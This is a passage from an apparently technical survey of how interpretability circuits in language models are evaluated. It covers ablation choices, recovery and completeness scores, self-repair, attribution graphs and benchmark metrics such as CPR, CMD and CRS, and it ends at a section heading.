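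Hanna and Mueller think the first circuit lacks many of the features that make the comma more likely. When they lowered the threshold for including a feature, recovery moved unsteadily towards 100% and got close only with many hundreds of features. They also calculated the ratio for each sentence and then averaged the ratios, so a few sentences with very small denominators may have inflated the 348%. They left every feature in the embedding and the first layer working, whether or not the circuit cited it, which helped both circuits.

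A recovery of 130% is no better than one of 70%, because both are equally far from what the model does. However, a search that maximises the score would select the 130% result.

### What replaces the uncited part

There are five common ways to ablate a component:

- *Zero ablation* sets its activation to zero.
- *Mean ablation* sets it to its average over a dataset.
- *Resample ablation* copies its activation from a run on another input, drawn at random.
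- *Counterfactual ablation* copies it from a run on a matched prompt. For an IOI prompt, this could be the same sentence with three unrelated names.
- *Optimal ablation* sets it to whichever constant does the least damage to the model's performance on the task.

Zero ablation removes all the information the component carries, while mean and resample ablation remove only what varies across the dataset. If every prompt in the dataset should be completed with a name, the average activation can still carry the information that a name comes next. A commenter on a blog post about Miller and colleagues' study noted that "mean ablation" is underspecified unless the dataset is stated. An average over general web text would remove that information, much as zero ablation would.

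Miller and colleagues show the consequence in a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew exactly because it was compiled from code. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The circuit must include this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but can omit it under resampling, which replaces the information with an identical copy. Conmy and colleagues had tested three search methods on this model and one other using resampling or an approximation to it, but had defined the true circuits by zero ablation. All three methods had seemed to miss parts of those circuits. When Miller and colleagues defined the true circuits by resampling instead, and made all three methods work on edges, each method recovered them perfectly. They argue that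 a set of prompts alone has no correct circuit, because the ablation partly determines the task.

Ablation can also give later components misleading values. *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, by Li and Janson, distinguishes this effect, called *spoofing*, from *deletion*, the loss of what the component carried about the current input. For example, a resampled activation from a prompt about Gary may make later heads respond as if Gary were in the sentence, and zero may be a value those heads never received in training. Li and Janson want to measure deletion alone, so they look for the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original. No other input-independent replacement does less damage on average over the task.

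They compared the methods on attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 Small, using the IOI task. For the median component, the increase in loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the increase under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. They infer that spoofing accounts for most of the loss increase under these three methods. The ratio for counterfactual ablation was much higher, at 89%. But counterfactual ablation needs a suitable matched prompt for every input, and a matched prompt still shares information with the original, such as the sentence template.

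The constants used in optimal ablation have to be fitted. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts each constant at the component's mean on the task and improves it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. The fitted constant can't depend on the individual prompt, but it can carry information about the task as a whole. If most prompts had the same answer, the constant could promote that answer, and the circuit would get credit for the constant's effect.

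### The dispute over mean ablation

*Causal scrubbing* argues for resampling from random inputs and makes three objections to zero and mean ablation.

First, they put the model in states it never normally reaches. If a component's activations lie on a ring, for example, their mean is at the centre, where no real activation lies.

The second is that the effect on the score is unpredictable. Redwood imagines a model that predicts a number and gives larger answers when an unimportant component is set to its mean. Mean ablation then makes the component look useful on data where the model usually guesses too high, and harmful on data where it usually guesses too low.

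The third objection is that these methods remove variation that the model relies on. Suppose a model normally uses components M1 and M2, but training switched off some components at random, so the model learned to use M3 when M2 is off. Someone claims that M2 doesn't matter. Setting M2 to zero activates M3, so the model does almost as well as before and the false claim passes. Resampling replaces M2's output with its output on another input, so performance drops and the claim fails.

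Gao and colleagues used mean ablation to find circuits in their weight-sparse transformers, and they answer each point. They argue that unusual states matter only if the circuit depends on nodes labeled irrelevant in the explanation, and that in that case the states should hurt performance much more often than they help. Unpredictable effects add noise and probably lower scores on average, so they are unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is. To guard against the third problem, Gao and colleagues ablate the circuit itself and confirm that the model can no longer do the task.

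The replies to the first two objections seem right about the direction of the error. Li and Janson's figures support them, since mean ablation did about three times the minimum possible damage to the median component. The reply to the third is weaker. In Redwood's example, the false explanation cites M1 and M3 but omits M2. It still passes the extra check, because the model needs M1 and so ablating M1 and M3 also destroys performance. Gao and colleagues say only that the check makes this problem less likely.

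Gao and colleagues also argue for mean ablation because it exposes parts of a circuit that patching between paired prompts misses, such as the name-copying components in the task about sets and strings. This is a good argument against closely matched prompts, but it is weaker against the random inputs that Redwood recommends, which would usually contain a different name. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacing irrelevant nodes with values from random training text is a stricter test than using the mean, and that it was much harder to satisfy with their early circuits. Their circuits are not fully faithful under the complete causal scrubbing test.

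Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a component not to matter. Li and Janson ask how well the model could do without the component, and by that standard M2 is dispensable because M3 can replace it. Redwood asks whether the model's behaviour depends on what the component is doing, and M2 then matters a great deal. Li and Janson's question is the relevant one for pruning a model, but an auditor who wants to know how the model works now needs the answer to Redwood's, which favours resampling.

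### Miller and colleagues' tests of published circuits

By 2024, researchers had published many circuits with recovery scores, but few had used the same procedure. Miller and colleagues compared seven such studies and found that no two ablated the model in exactly the same way. They then re-scored three published circuits while varying the ablation method.

The IOI circuit's original score of 87% came from mean-ablating whole nodes and keeping each component only at the token positions where the circuit uses it. Using resampled activations instead of the mean lowered the score. Ablating edges instead of nodes, while still keeping components only at those positions, raised the median score to well over 100%, although this procedure matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis most closely. Ablating the uncited part at every position lowered the score again. Across combinations of these choices,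 scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean, and it was higher for one order of the names than for the other.

Another of the three circuits recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the entire model gave an accuracy of about 33%, the same as random guessing. Resampling the entire model from prompts about athletes in other sports gave 0%, because the replacement activations pointed to a wrong sport every time. The choice of ablation therefore changes the baseline as well as the circuit's score.

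Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit in the form in which it was stated, so a circuit defined as a set of edges should be tested by ablating edges. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) add that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit-discovery methods. Their software reports several checks instead of a single score.

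### Choosing between circuits of equal size

A score that varies with the procedure could still be useful if it reliably ranked better circuits above worse ones. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by comparing pairs of circuits with the same number of components.

They scored each circuit twice. The first score was its KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts, with the uncited edges resampled, set to their mean or set to zero. The second was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts, with the uncited edges always resampled. For the task of continuing a range of years, the second score was instead how often the circuit gave a later year. They call a pair of circuits *misranked* if the one with the better KL divergence does worse on the second score. Dividing by a common baseline wouldn't change the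 order of two circuits, so the results apply to recovery as well.

The study covered four tasks with previously published circuits, including IOI, and ten small models built to contain a known algorithm. In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues made variants of each known circuit by swapping anywhere from one component to 75% of its components for others. On the four published tasks, KL divergence misranked 4% to 8% of pairs of variants under resampling. On the year task, switching from resampling to zero ablation raised the rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the circuits wrongly ranked higher were worse by 26 percentage points on average.

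In the second experiment, the circuits came from four automatic search methods. EAP estimates the importance of every edge from gradients, and EAP-IG refines the estimate by averaging gradients at several points. ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, removes edges one at a time, and Edge-SP learns which edges to keep. Geng and colleagues ran each method 30 times per task and compared the resulting circuits with one another. The misranking rates on the four published tasks were:

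| Search method | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

On the ten constructed models, ACDC under zero ablation had the highest rate of misranked pairs, 51.9%, which is about what a coin toss would give. Changing the score didn't help much. Under resampling, the pooled rate on the published tasks was 18.0% for KL divergence, 16.4% for logit difference and 17.6% for probability difference.

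In the resampling column, the wrongly preferred circuits were worse by only 1 to 2 percentage points on average, which is one or two answers on 100 test prompts. Many of these pairs were probably near-ties that a different sample of prompts would order differently. KL divergence and agreement on the top answer also measure different things, since a tiny shift in probabilities can change the top answer and a large one can leave it unchanged. The second score always uses resampling, so its disagreement with mean or zero ablation doesn't prove that either is wrong. Someone who prefers mean ablation could read the same disagreement as evidence against resampling. These caveats don't easily account for the larger failures, though. Under zero ablation, the Edge-SP circuits that KL divergence wrongly preferred were worse by almost 12 points on average.

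Geng and colleagues think the cause is that ablation changes the inputs of the remaining components, so a circuit can score well because it tolerates the replacement values. To test this, they took 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and restored the full model's normal signals on some of the uncited edges, trying up to 50 combinations of edges per pair. In 96 pairs, at least one combination corrected the order on both sets of prompts, and in 60, restoring about 5% of the available groups of edges was enough. This supports their explanation, but a pair has only two possible orders, so 50 attempts will sometimes succeed by luck. The restored signals may also give a circuit information that it could not have computed itself, so Geng and colleagues do not propose restoration as a way to score circuits.

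## Testing whether something was left out

A circuit can have high recovery even when the rest of the model has a second way of producing the behaviour. A search that favours small circuits will tend to leave out any second way it finds.

### The subset test

Suppose a model has two identical pathways, P and Q, each with two components in series. The model gives the right answer and scores 4 if at least one pathway works, and scores 0 otherwise. If a researcher cites only P and ablates everything else, the model still scores 4, so recovery is 100%. Adding Q would double the size of the circuit without raising recovery.

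Wang and colleagues designed a test for this case. With *F*, *M* and *C* as in the recovery formula, let *K* be any set of components taken from the circuit. The circuit is complete if its *incompleteness score*,

|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|,

is small for every choice of *K*. In other words, ablating the same components should do the same damage to the circuit as to the model. The OR model gives these results:

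| Circuit *C* | Ablated set *K* | *C* without *K* | *M* without *K* | Incompleteness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | nothing | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| P | one component of P | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| P | all of P | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| P and Q | all of P | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| P and Q | one component of each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top row is the ordinary comparison of circuit and model, which P passes. Ablating any part of P shows that Q is missing from the circuit, because the model still has it. The circuit with both pathways passes for every *K*.

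Even the full test misses some omissions. *K* contains only cited components, so the uncited ones keep running in every version of the model the test uses. If two uncited components have opposite effects that always cancel, leaving both out of the circuit never changes the score.

The larger problem, as with testing for minimality, is the number of subsets. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have 67 million subsets, and Conmy and colleagues' 68 edges have about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup>. Testing each subset requires running both the ablated circuit and the ablated model on many prompts.

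### Two IOI circuits under the test

Wang and colleagues therefore sampled subsets in three ways:

- They drew ten sets of heads at random.
- They ablated whole classes of heads, such as all the Name Mover Heads.
- They built ten sets by greedy search, adding one head at a time and choosing, from a random handful, the one that did most to raise the incompleteness score.

A naive circuit, put through the same tests for comparison, has 13 heads. It leaves out the backup heads, the heads that lower the right answer's logit, and a few others. Its logit difference is within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's differs by 0.46, so anyone choosing by size and recovery would prefer the naive circuit.

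The 26-head circuit had low incompleteness scores on all the random sets and whole classes, while the naive circuit often did much worse than the model after the same ablation. The greedy search found sets with high incompleteness scores for both circuits. For the 26-head circuit, the score reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference (by coincidence, the same percentage as the circuit's recovery). One of the greedy sets combined two Name Mover Heads with three heads that help detect the repeated name. Wang and colleagues could not work out from such mixtures what their circuit was missing.

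The greedy result shows that the circuit does not behave like the model under every ablation. It is hard to know how much weight to give this, because the model's behavior with five carefully chosen heads missing may have little to do with how it handles ordinary prompts. The result also depends on how thorough the search is. Had Wang and colleagues stopped after the random sets and the classes, they would have reported a complete circuit. An incompleteness score therefore needs a description of the search that produced it, because the largest gap found is only a lower bound on the largest gap that exists. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* proposes statistical tests of similar criteria that don't require a search through circuits.

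### Self-repair

While both pathways in the OR model are always active, GPT-2 Small's backup heads take on a larger role only after an ablation. This is known as *self-repair*, and it is why knocking out all the Name Mover Heads did so little damage.

Wang and colleagues compared each head's direct effect on the output before and after this knockout. They found that heads that had contributed slightly to the right name became the main contributors, and they labelled eight of these Backup Name Mover Heads, using a cutoff they call arbitrary. Four of the eight had already behaved much like Name Mover Heads before the knockout. The other four had not; two of them, for example, copied both names equally. The heads that normally push the output away from the right name did so less strongly after the knockout, and one began to push towards it.

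The cause is unclear. Wang and colleagues suspect dropout, which switches off random components during training, as in Redwood's example. They leave open whether the effect occurs outside this task.

Because of self-repair, ablating a component can have a much smaller effect than the component's contribution in the intact model. Self-repair also makes it harder to say what a complete circuit should contain. Two of the eight backup heads changed the score by only 0.04, even after Wang and colleagues had removed other heads to expose the backups' contribution. A lower cutoff would have included more heads with effects of this size.

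Whether an explanation should include the backup heads seems to depend on its use. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour from a model needs to know about them, because removing only the main heads will fail. Someone who wants to know how the model handles an ordinary prompt could reasonably leave out a head that does almost nothing on such prompts. The subset test penalises the omission in both cases.

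### Removing the whole circuit

A test that needs less compute is to ablate the entire circuit, leave the rest of the model running and see whether the behaviour survives. This is the subset test run only for *K* = *C*. It detects the omission when a researcher cites only P, because Q still gives the right answer.

However, any circuit that contains a bottleneck will pass the removal test. In GPT-2 Small, knocking out the first MLP alone makes the average logit difference on IOI negative. An explanation that cited only this MLP would therefore pass, although it would explain nothing about how the model chooses between two names. Also requiring high recovery rules out this example, but not a circuit like A and C in the earlier toy model.

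Yu and colleagues adopted the removal test because they considered randomly sampled subsets an unreliable substitute for all subsets. They also built it into their search, which rewards circuits whose removal makes the model's possible answers equally likely. On IOI, where chance accuracy is 50% because there are two names to choose from, accuracy after removal was between 49% and 58% for all five methods they compared. These figures don't support their claim that the model can still do the task after circuits from earlier methods are removed. One of the five circuits, from ACDC, was right only 51.6% of the time when it ran alone, so the model needed it for the task but it wasn't enough by itself.

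Removing one of Yu and colleagues' own circuits lowered accuracy to 21% on a grammar task ("Many girls insulted", followed by "themselves" or "herself"). The rest of the model still contained information about which answer was right, because it picked the wrong one 79% of the time and guessing would have been wrong only about 50% of the time. A fall to 21% is therefore not a better result than a fall to 50%.

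Gao and colleagues call their version of the test *inverse pruning*. They ablated the few nodes in a circuit, left the rest of the weight-sparse model intact, and found that performance on the task dropped severely. Ablating larger circuits did only slightly more damage. The nodes in even the small circuits are therefore necessary as a group, but other nodes may also be involved.

Removal tests are most useful when their results vary between circuits with the same recovery. *Sparse Transformer* provides a clear case. Its model has five layers, was trained on short children's stories, and allows only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. For each of 16 prompts, a search added neurons to a circuit, up to a limit of 50. The score was the probability that the circuit gave to the right next word, divided by the probability that the full model gave it. On 15 of the prompts,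 the circuit reached 95%, and it needed a median of 12 neurons to do so. Ablating those neurons instead of all the others had very different effects:

| Prompt | Next word | Neurons in circuit | Probability kept by circuit alone | Probability left after removing circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He washed his hands before sitting at the dinner" | table | 19 | 96% | 1% |
| "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" | eat | 11 | 96% | 20% |
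| "She opened the book and started to" | read | 10 | 96% | 60% |
| "She brushed her hair and looked in the" | mirror | 3 | 96% | 91% |

Recovery can't distinguish these four circuits. The removal test shows that the three neurons for "mirror" are one of several routes to the same word. Removing a 20-neuron version of that circuit still left 63% of the probability. As a control, ablating 11 random neurons left 99.8% of the probability of "eat", so the drop to 20% depends on which 11 neurons are removed.

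The 96% probably makes the circuits look somewhat better than they are. The ratio doesn't subtract a baseline, and the ablation covers only neurons, so a circuit's score includes anything the attention heads can do without the neurons.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, argue that most searches find incomplete circuits because they test components in only one direction. They imagine a component B that receives signals from A<sub>1</sub> and A<sub>2</sub>, and distinguish three cases. In an AND gate, B needs both signals; in an OR gate, either is enough; and in an ADDER gate, each signal contributes its own share.

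One can test A<sub>1</sub> with a normal prompt and a corrupted one, such as an IOI prompt in which another name replaces the second "John". *Noising* runs the model on the normal prompt but swaps in A<sub>1</sub>'s activation from the corrupted prompt. *Denoising* runs the model on the corrupted prompt but restores A<sub>1</sub>'s normal activation. A search keeps A<sub>1</sub> if the swap changes the output.

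| Gate | Noising A<sub>1</sub> alone | Denoising A<sub>1</sub> alone |
|---|---|---|
| AND | B fails, so the search keeps A<sub>1</sub> | B still lacks A<sub>2</sub>, so the search misses A<sub>1</sub> |
| OR | A<sub>2</sub> is enough, so the search misses A<sub>1</sub> | B works again, so the search keeps A<sub>1</sub> |
| ADDER | B loses A<sub>1</sub>'s share, so the search keeps A<sub>1</sub> | B regains A<sub>1</sub>'s share, so the search keeps A<sub>1</sub> |

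Most search methods use noising, so they can miss edges of OR gates. ACDC drops whichever edge of an OR gate it tests first, because removing that edge changes nothing, and then keeps the other because it has become essential. EAP, which scores each edge separately, can miss both.

Chen and colleagues derive the smallest circuit that does best on each kind of test. For the recovery test, it contains every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. For the removal test, it contains every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate, since cutting one input is enough to disable the gate. A circuit can therefore pass the removal test and still omit half of the inputs an AND gate needs. The derivation assumes that each gate feeds the output directly. In a deeper network, bottlenecks let even smaller circuits pass.

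To fix this, they run the search in both directions and combine the results. Edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates, edges that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find belong to ADDER gates. The two searches have to return about the same number of edges, or some ADDER edges will appear in only one list and be mislabeled.

Chen and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 Small with three search methods and three tasks, for circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size, and the difference was largest for EAP. The combined circuits also varied less from run to run. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, two runs disagreed on about 90 fewer edges on average with a method that learns which edges to keep, and on about 22 fewer with ACDC. This fits the idea that noising picks one edge of an OR gate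 more or less arbitrarily.

In the IOI circuit, OR gates mostly received edges from heads with the same function, as expected of backups, while AND gates tended to combine heads with different functions. Chen and colleagues also removed one or two edges at a time and found that losing a single OR edge made little difference. This check is weaker than it looks because the edges they labelled OR were the ones that had already made little difference under noising.

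The combined circuits were no better than noising circuits at reproducing the model's output, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is mostly theoretical. But their analysis predicts this lack of improvement, since one edge per OR gate is already enough for full recovery.

Self-repair is a harder problem for the method. A backup that stays inactive until another head fails has almost no signal in the normal run for noising to remove or denoising to restore, so testing one component at a time would miss it either way. The gates describe components that are all active at once, and some of GPT-2 Small's backups only partly fit that description.

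### Influence through error terms

Anthropic's attribution graphs approach completeness differently, without ablation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of a model's MLPs from a few active features. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with these predictions gives an imperfect copy of the model. For an 18-layer model, the best copy predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a set of test prompts.

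To study a single prompt, they add an *error term* wherever the prediction differs from the MLP's real output, and they hold the model's attention patterns fixed. The copy then matches the original exactly on that prompt. Recovery is therefore 100% by construction and uninformative, so they instead measure how much of the output depends on the error terms.

They draw a graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. Each edge has a weight for how much one node contributes to another. They take the absolute values of the weights and scale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If *A* is the table of these scaled weights, then

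*B* = *A* + *A*<sup>2</sup> + *A*<sup>3</sup> + … = (*I* − *A*)<sup>−1</sup> − *I*

gives the total influence of each node on every other, summed over paths of every length (*I* is the identity matrix).

The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that traces all the way back to the prompt's tokens. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from a feature and 20% from an error term, and the feature gets half of its own input from a token and half from another error term. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The *completeness score* also counts influence that is only partly explained. It measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than error terms, so it includes the full 80% of the output's input that comes from the feature, even though the feature is only half explained.

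On one example prompt, a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Transcoders that handle each layer separately, with the same total number of features, scored 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement scores differ more because errors compound along a path. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones. Losing 20% at each of 2.3 steps leaves 60%, and losing 22% at each of 3.7 steps leaves 40%, close to the replacement scores on the first prompt.

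These graphs are too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them and count every pruned node as an error. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. The score fell to 0.70 with 55 nodes, which is their default level of pruning, and to 0.58 with 27.

The scores do reflect some failures. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error terms, and the graph could not show why the model refused.

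Other omissions don't lower the scores. Because attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It omits the essential step, which is that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because that word also followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph also omits how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

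The graph also omits inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. Explaining why the model invents an answer requires knowing what kept those features off, but they don't appear in the graph unless a researcher adds them. A backup that is inactive on the prompt would be missing for the same reason, so a graph with a completeness score of 1 could still fail the subset test.

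Finally, both scores describe the copy, which may work differently from the model. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the same activations in both, the effects one layer later were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over later layers. A shorter path can raise the replacement score and make this problem worse. On a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders showed a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another across layers, while the cross-layer transcoder collapsed the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer. The graph with fewer steps is easier to read and leaves less room for errors to compound, but if the model does work by gradual reinforcement, it is a less accurate account of the computation.

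## Combining size and recovery in one number

Most automatic searches produce a family of circuits. With EAP-IG's importance scores, for example, researchers can keep the top 100 edges, the top 1,000 or any other number. Plotting recovery against the number of edges kept gives a curve that starts at 0% and ends at 100% but may not rise steadily in between.

To compare two search methods or two models, researchers usually reduce each curve to a single number. They either set a recovery target and report the size of the smallest circuit that reaches it, or report the area under the curve. If one curve is higher than the other at every size and neither goes above 100%, the method or model with the higher curve ranks higher on both numbers. If the curves cross, the ranking can depend on which number is used.

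### The smallest circuit that reaches a target

Gao and colleagues used a target to compare weight-sparse transformers with dense ones. For each of their 20 Python tasks, they look for the smallest circuit in three steps:

1. Every node gets a trainable number, and the search ablates the node unless its number is positive.
2. Training adjusts the numbers to reduce the loss on the task plus a penalty for every node that still works. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead.
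3. The search then varies the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a probability of 86% for the right token.

The settings of this search, such as the size of the penalty, strongly affect the result, so Gao and colleagues used 256 pruning runs to tune them for each combination of model and task.

Unlike a percentage of recovery, a fixed loss target requires the circuits of both models to do the task equally well, however well the full models do it. But it doesn't require a circuit to match its own model. If the full model has a loss of 0.01, a circuit with a loss of 0.15 still passes, even though it is noticeably less confident.

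Gao and colleagues average over tasks with the geometric mean, which is the 20th root of the product of the 20 edge counts. Circuits of 10, 100 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100 and an ordinary mean of 370, so one very large circuit affects the geometric mean less. By this measure, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model with a similar average pretraining loss on general Python code. The ratio of 16 is typical across tasks, and could come from ratios of 4 on half the tasks and 64 on the other half.

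Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison for a range of target losses, and the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at all of them, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of 0.15. This ratio counts edges, and it would probably be smaller if it counted nodes. The search penalises nodes, and any given set of nodes has far fewer edges in a model whose weights are mostly zero. Having fewer edges is still a real advantage of sparse models, because absent weights need no explanation.

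The smallest circuit that a search finds also depends on the search. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a reinforcement learning agent to remove edges from GPT-2 Small's graph and compared it with ACDC and EAP-IG. The target was 90% recovery, measured by KL divergence:

| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | Khadka's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| indirect object identification | 211 edges | 1,000 | 1,123 |
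| continuing a range of years | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| a simple syllogism | 108 | not reached with 3,000 | 290 |
| naming a country's capital | not reached (best 72%) | not reached with 3,000 | not reached (best 89%) |

On IOI, the count varies by a factor of five for the same model, task and target. Part of this variation comes from overshoot, since the agent's circuit recovers 96% and ACDC's recovers 90%. The last row has no count because the agent missed the target, but a curve would show that it came within a point with 650 edges.

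Comparing circuits by their size at a recovery target also ignores anything they do beyond reaching it. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) took the smallest IOI circuits they had tested that recovered at least 85% of GPT-2 Small's logit difference on a validation set. The circuit from Bhaskar and colleagues' Edge Pruning had about 260 edges, and the one from EAP-IG had 6,498, a fifth of the graph. On prompts that the model gets wrong, the smaller circuit gave the model's answer only 17.6% of the time under resampling, compared with 51.4% for the larger one. On prompts that the model gets right, the rates were 93.7% and 97.8%. The model makes mistakes on only about 1% of IOI prompts, so those prompts hardly affect the average logit difference, and a circuit can reach the target without reproducing the mistakes.

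### CPR and CMD

*MIB* avoids choosing a target by averaging over circuit sizes. It defines two scores. The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the recovery curve. The *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, which represents full recovery. If *f*(*k*) is the recovery of the circuit that keeps a share *k* of the edges, then

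CPR = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *f*(*k*) d*k* and CMD = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*.

A high CPR is good, and so is a low CMD. The benchmark measures recovery at ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges and joins the points with straight lines. Here is the same calculation for two imaginary methods, with only four points each:

| Method | *f*(0) | *f*(0.1) | *f*(0.5) | *f*(1) | CPR | CMD |
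|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.925 | 0.075 |
| B | 0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.22 | 0.32 |

For method A, the CPR is the sum of each interval's width times the average recovery across it: 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.925. Its CMD is 1 − 0.925 = 0.075. The two scores add up to 1 for any curve that never exceeds full recovery, so they rank methods with such curves identically.

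Method B's circuits exceed full recovery at most sizes. CPR counts the excess in their favour and ranks B first, while CMD counts it as error and ranks A first. *MIB* treats CPR as suited to finding the components that promote a behaviour, and CMD as suited to explaining everything the model does, including the effects of components that work against the right answer.

This kind of overshoot is common. On IOI in Google's Gemma-2 2B, EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20, so its circuits favour the right name about three times as strongly as the model does, averaged over sizes. Its CMD on the same task is 0.04, which is close to perfect. A single curve could not produce both numbers, because CMD is always at least the difference between CPR and 1. Both are possible because the benchmark builds a different set of circuits for each measure. For CPR, it keeps the edges with the highest scores, while for CMD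 it keeps those with the largest absolute scores, including edges that lower performance.

Nikankin and colleagues (2025) point out in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* that ranking edges by absolute score can include too many harmful ones. They fill a fixed share of the circuit with the most helpful edges, then choose the rest by absolute score.

To compare circuits made of different units, *MIB* converts everything into edges. A node counts as all of its outgoing edges, and one of a node's *d* neurons counts as 1/*d* of them. This makes node circuits expensive, and they did poorly on most tasks. The benchmark's other main findings, across four language models and four kinds of task, were:

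- One version of EAP-IG did best on average on both scores.
- Measuring the effect of each edge exactly, by patching one edge at a time, was not reliably better than estimating it. On IOI, exact patching had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 Small, against 0.03 for EAP-IG, but 0.49 against 0.02 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B. Exact patching is slow, so it used fewer examples, and the effects of single edges may not predict what happens when many change together.
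- Searches that used counterfactual ablation beat those that used mean or optimal ablation. The benchmark scores circuits with counterfactual ablation, so this was to be expected.

*MIB* also includes a small transformer with a known IOI circuit, so we can check directly whether a method ranks the right edges highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the version of EAP-IG with the best areas scored 0.71, and plain EAP with mean ablation scored 0.78. In GPT-2 Small, the same two methods had CMDs of 0.03 and 0.29. A much better area did not come with a better ranking of the true edges, though the ranking was tested on only one small model.

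*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that different teams led on the two scores in a later competition on the benchmark. Nikankin and colleagues had especially strong CMDs, and a method that averages the edge scores of four other methods had the strongest CPRs. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, that method raised the CPR from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43. This increase is progress for someone looking for components that promote the right name, but it moves the circuits' behavior further from the model's.

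### The weight given to small circuits

Both areas use a linear scale for circuit size, so circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges take up half the range of sizes. Circuits with up to 1% of the edges, or about 325 in GPT-2 Small, take up one hundredth. The part of the curve for circuits that a person could read in full, such as Conmy and colleagues' 68-edge circuit, therefore hardly affects the score.

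*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) proposes a *circuit recognition score* (CRS) that averages recovery over sizes on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% of the edges counts as much as the range from 10% to 100%. The score treats any recovery above 1 as 1.

One comparison uses two rankings of components for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. Even the smallest circuits built from the first ranking recover some of the behaviour, while those built from the second recover nothing until they contain about 1% of the components, and then overshoot.

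| Ranking | CPR | 1 − CMD | CRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| recovers early | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| recovers late and overshoots | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

The late ranking scores slightly better than the early one on CPR and CMD, even though CMD penalises its overshoot, because the smallest circuits have almost no weight in either metric. The early ranking scores clearly better on CRS.

CRS has the opposite weakness, since a circuit that doubles the model's preference for the right answer gets the maximum score. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their own search method with Matryoshka Attribution on 12 combinations of model and task from *MIB*. Matryoshka Attribution had higher CPR and CRS, but its circuits overshot the model's preference so far that its average CMD was about 0.92, against 0.24 for their method.

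*Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single prompt, keeps the curve of score against size but changes the score to penalise recovery above 100%. The score at each size is 1 minus the distance from full recovery, with negative results set to zero, so recoveries of 70% and 130% both score 0.7.

### Two models whose curves cross

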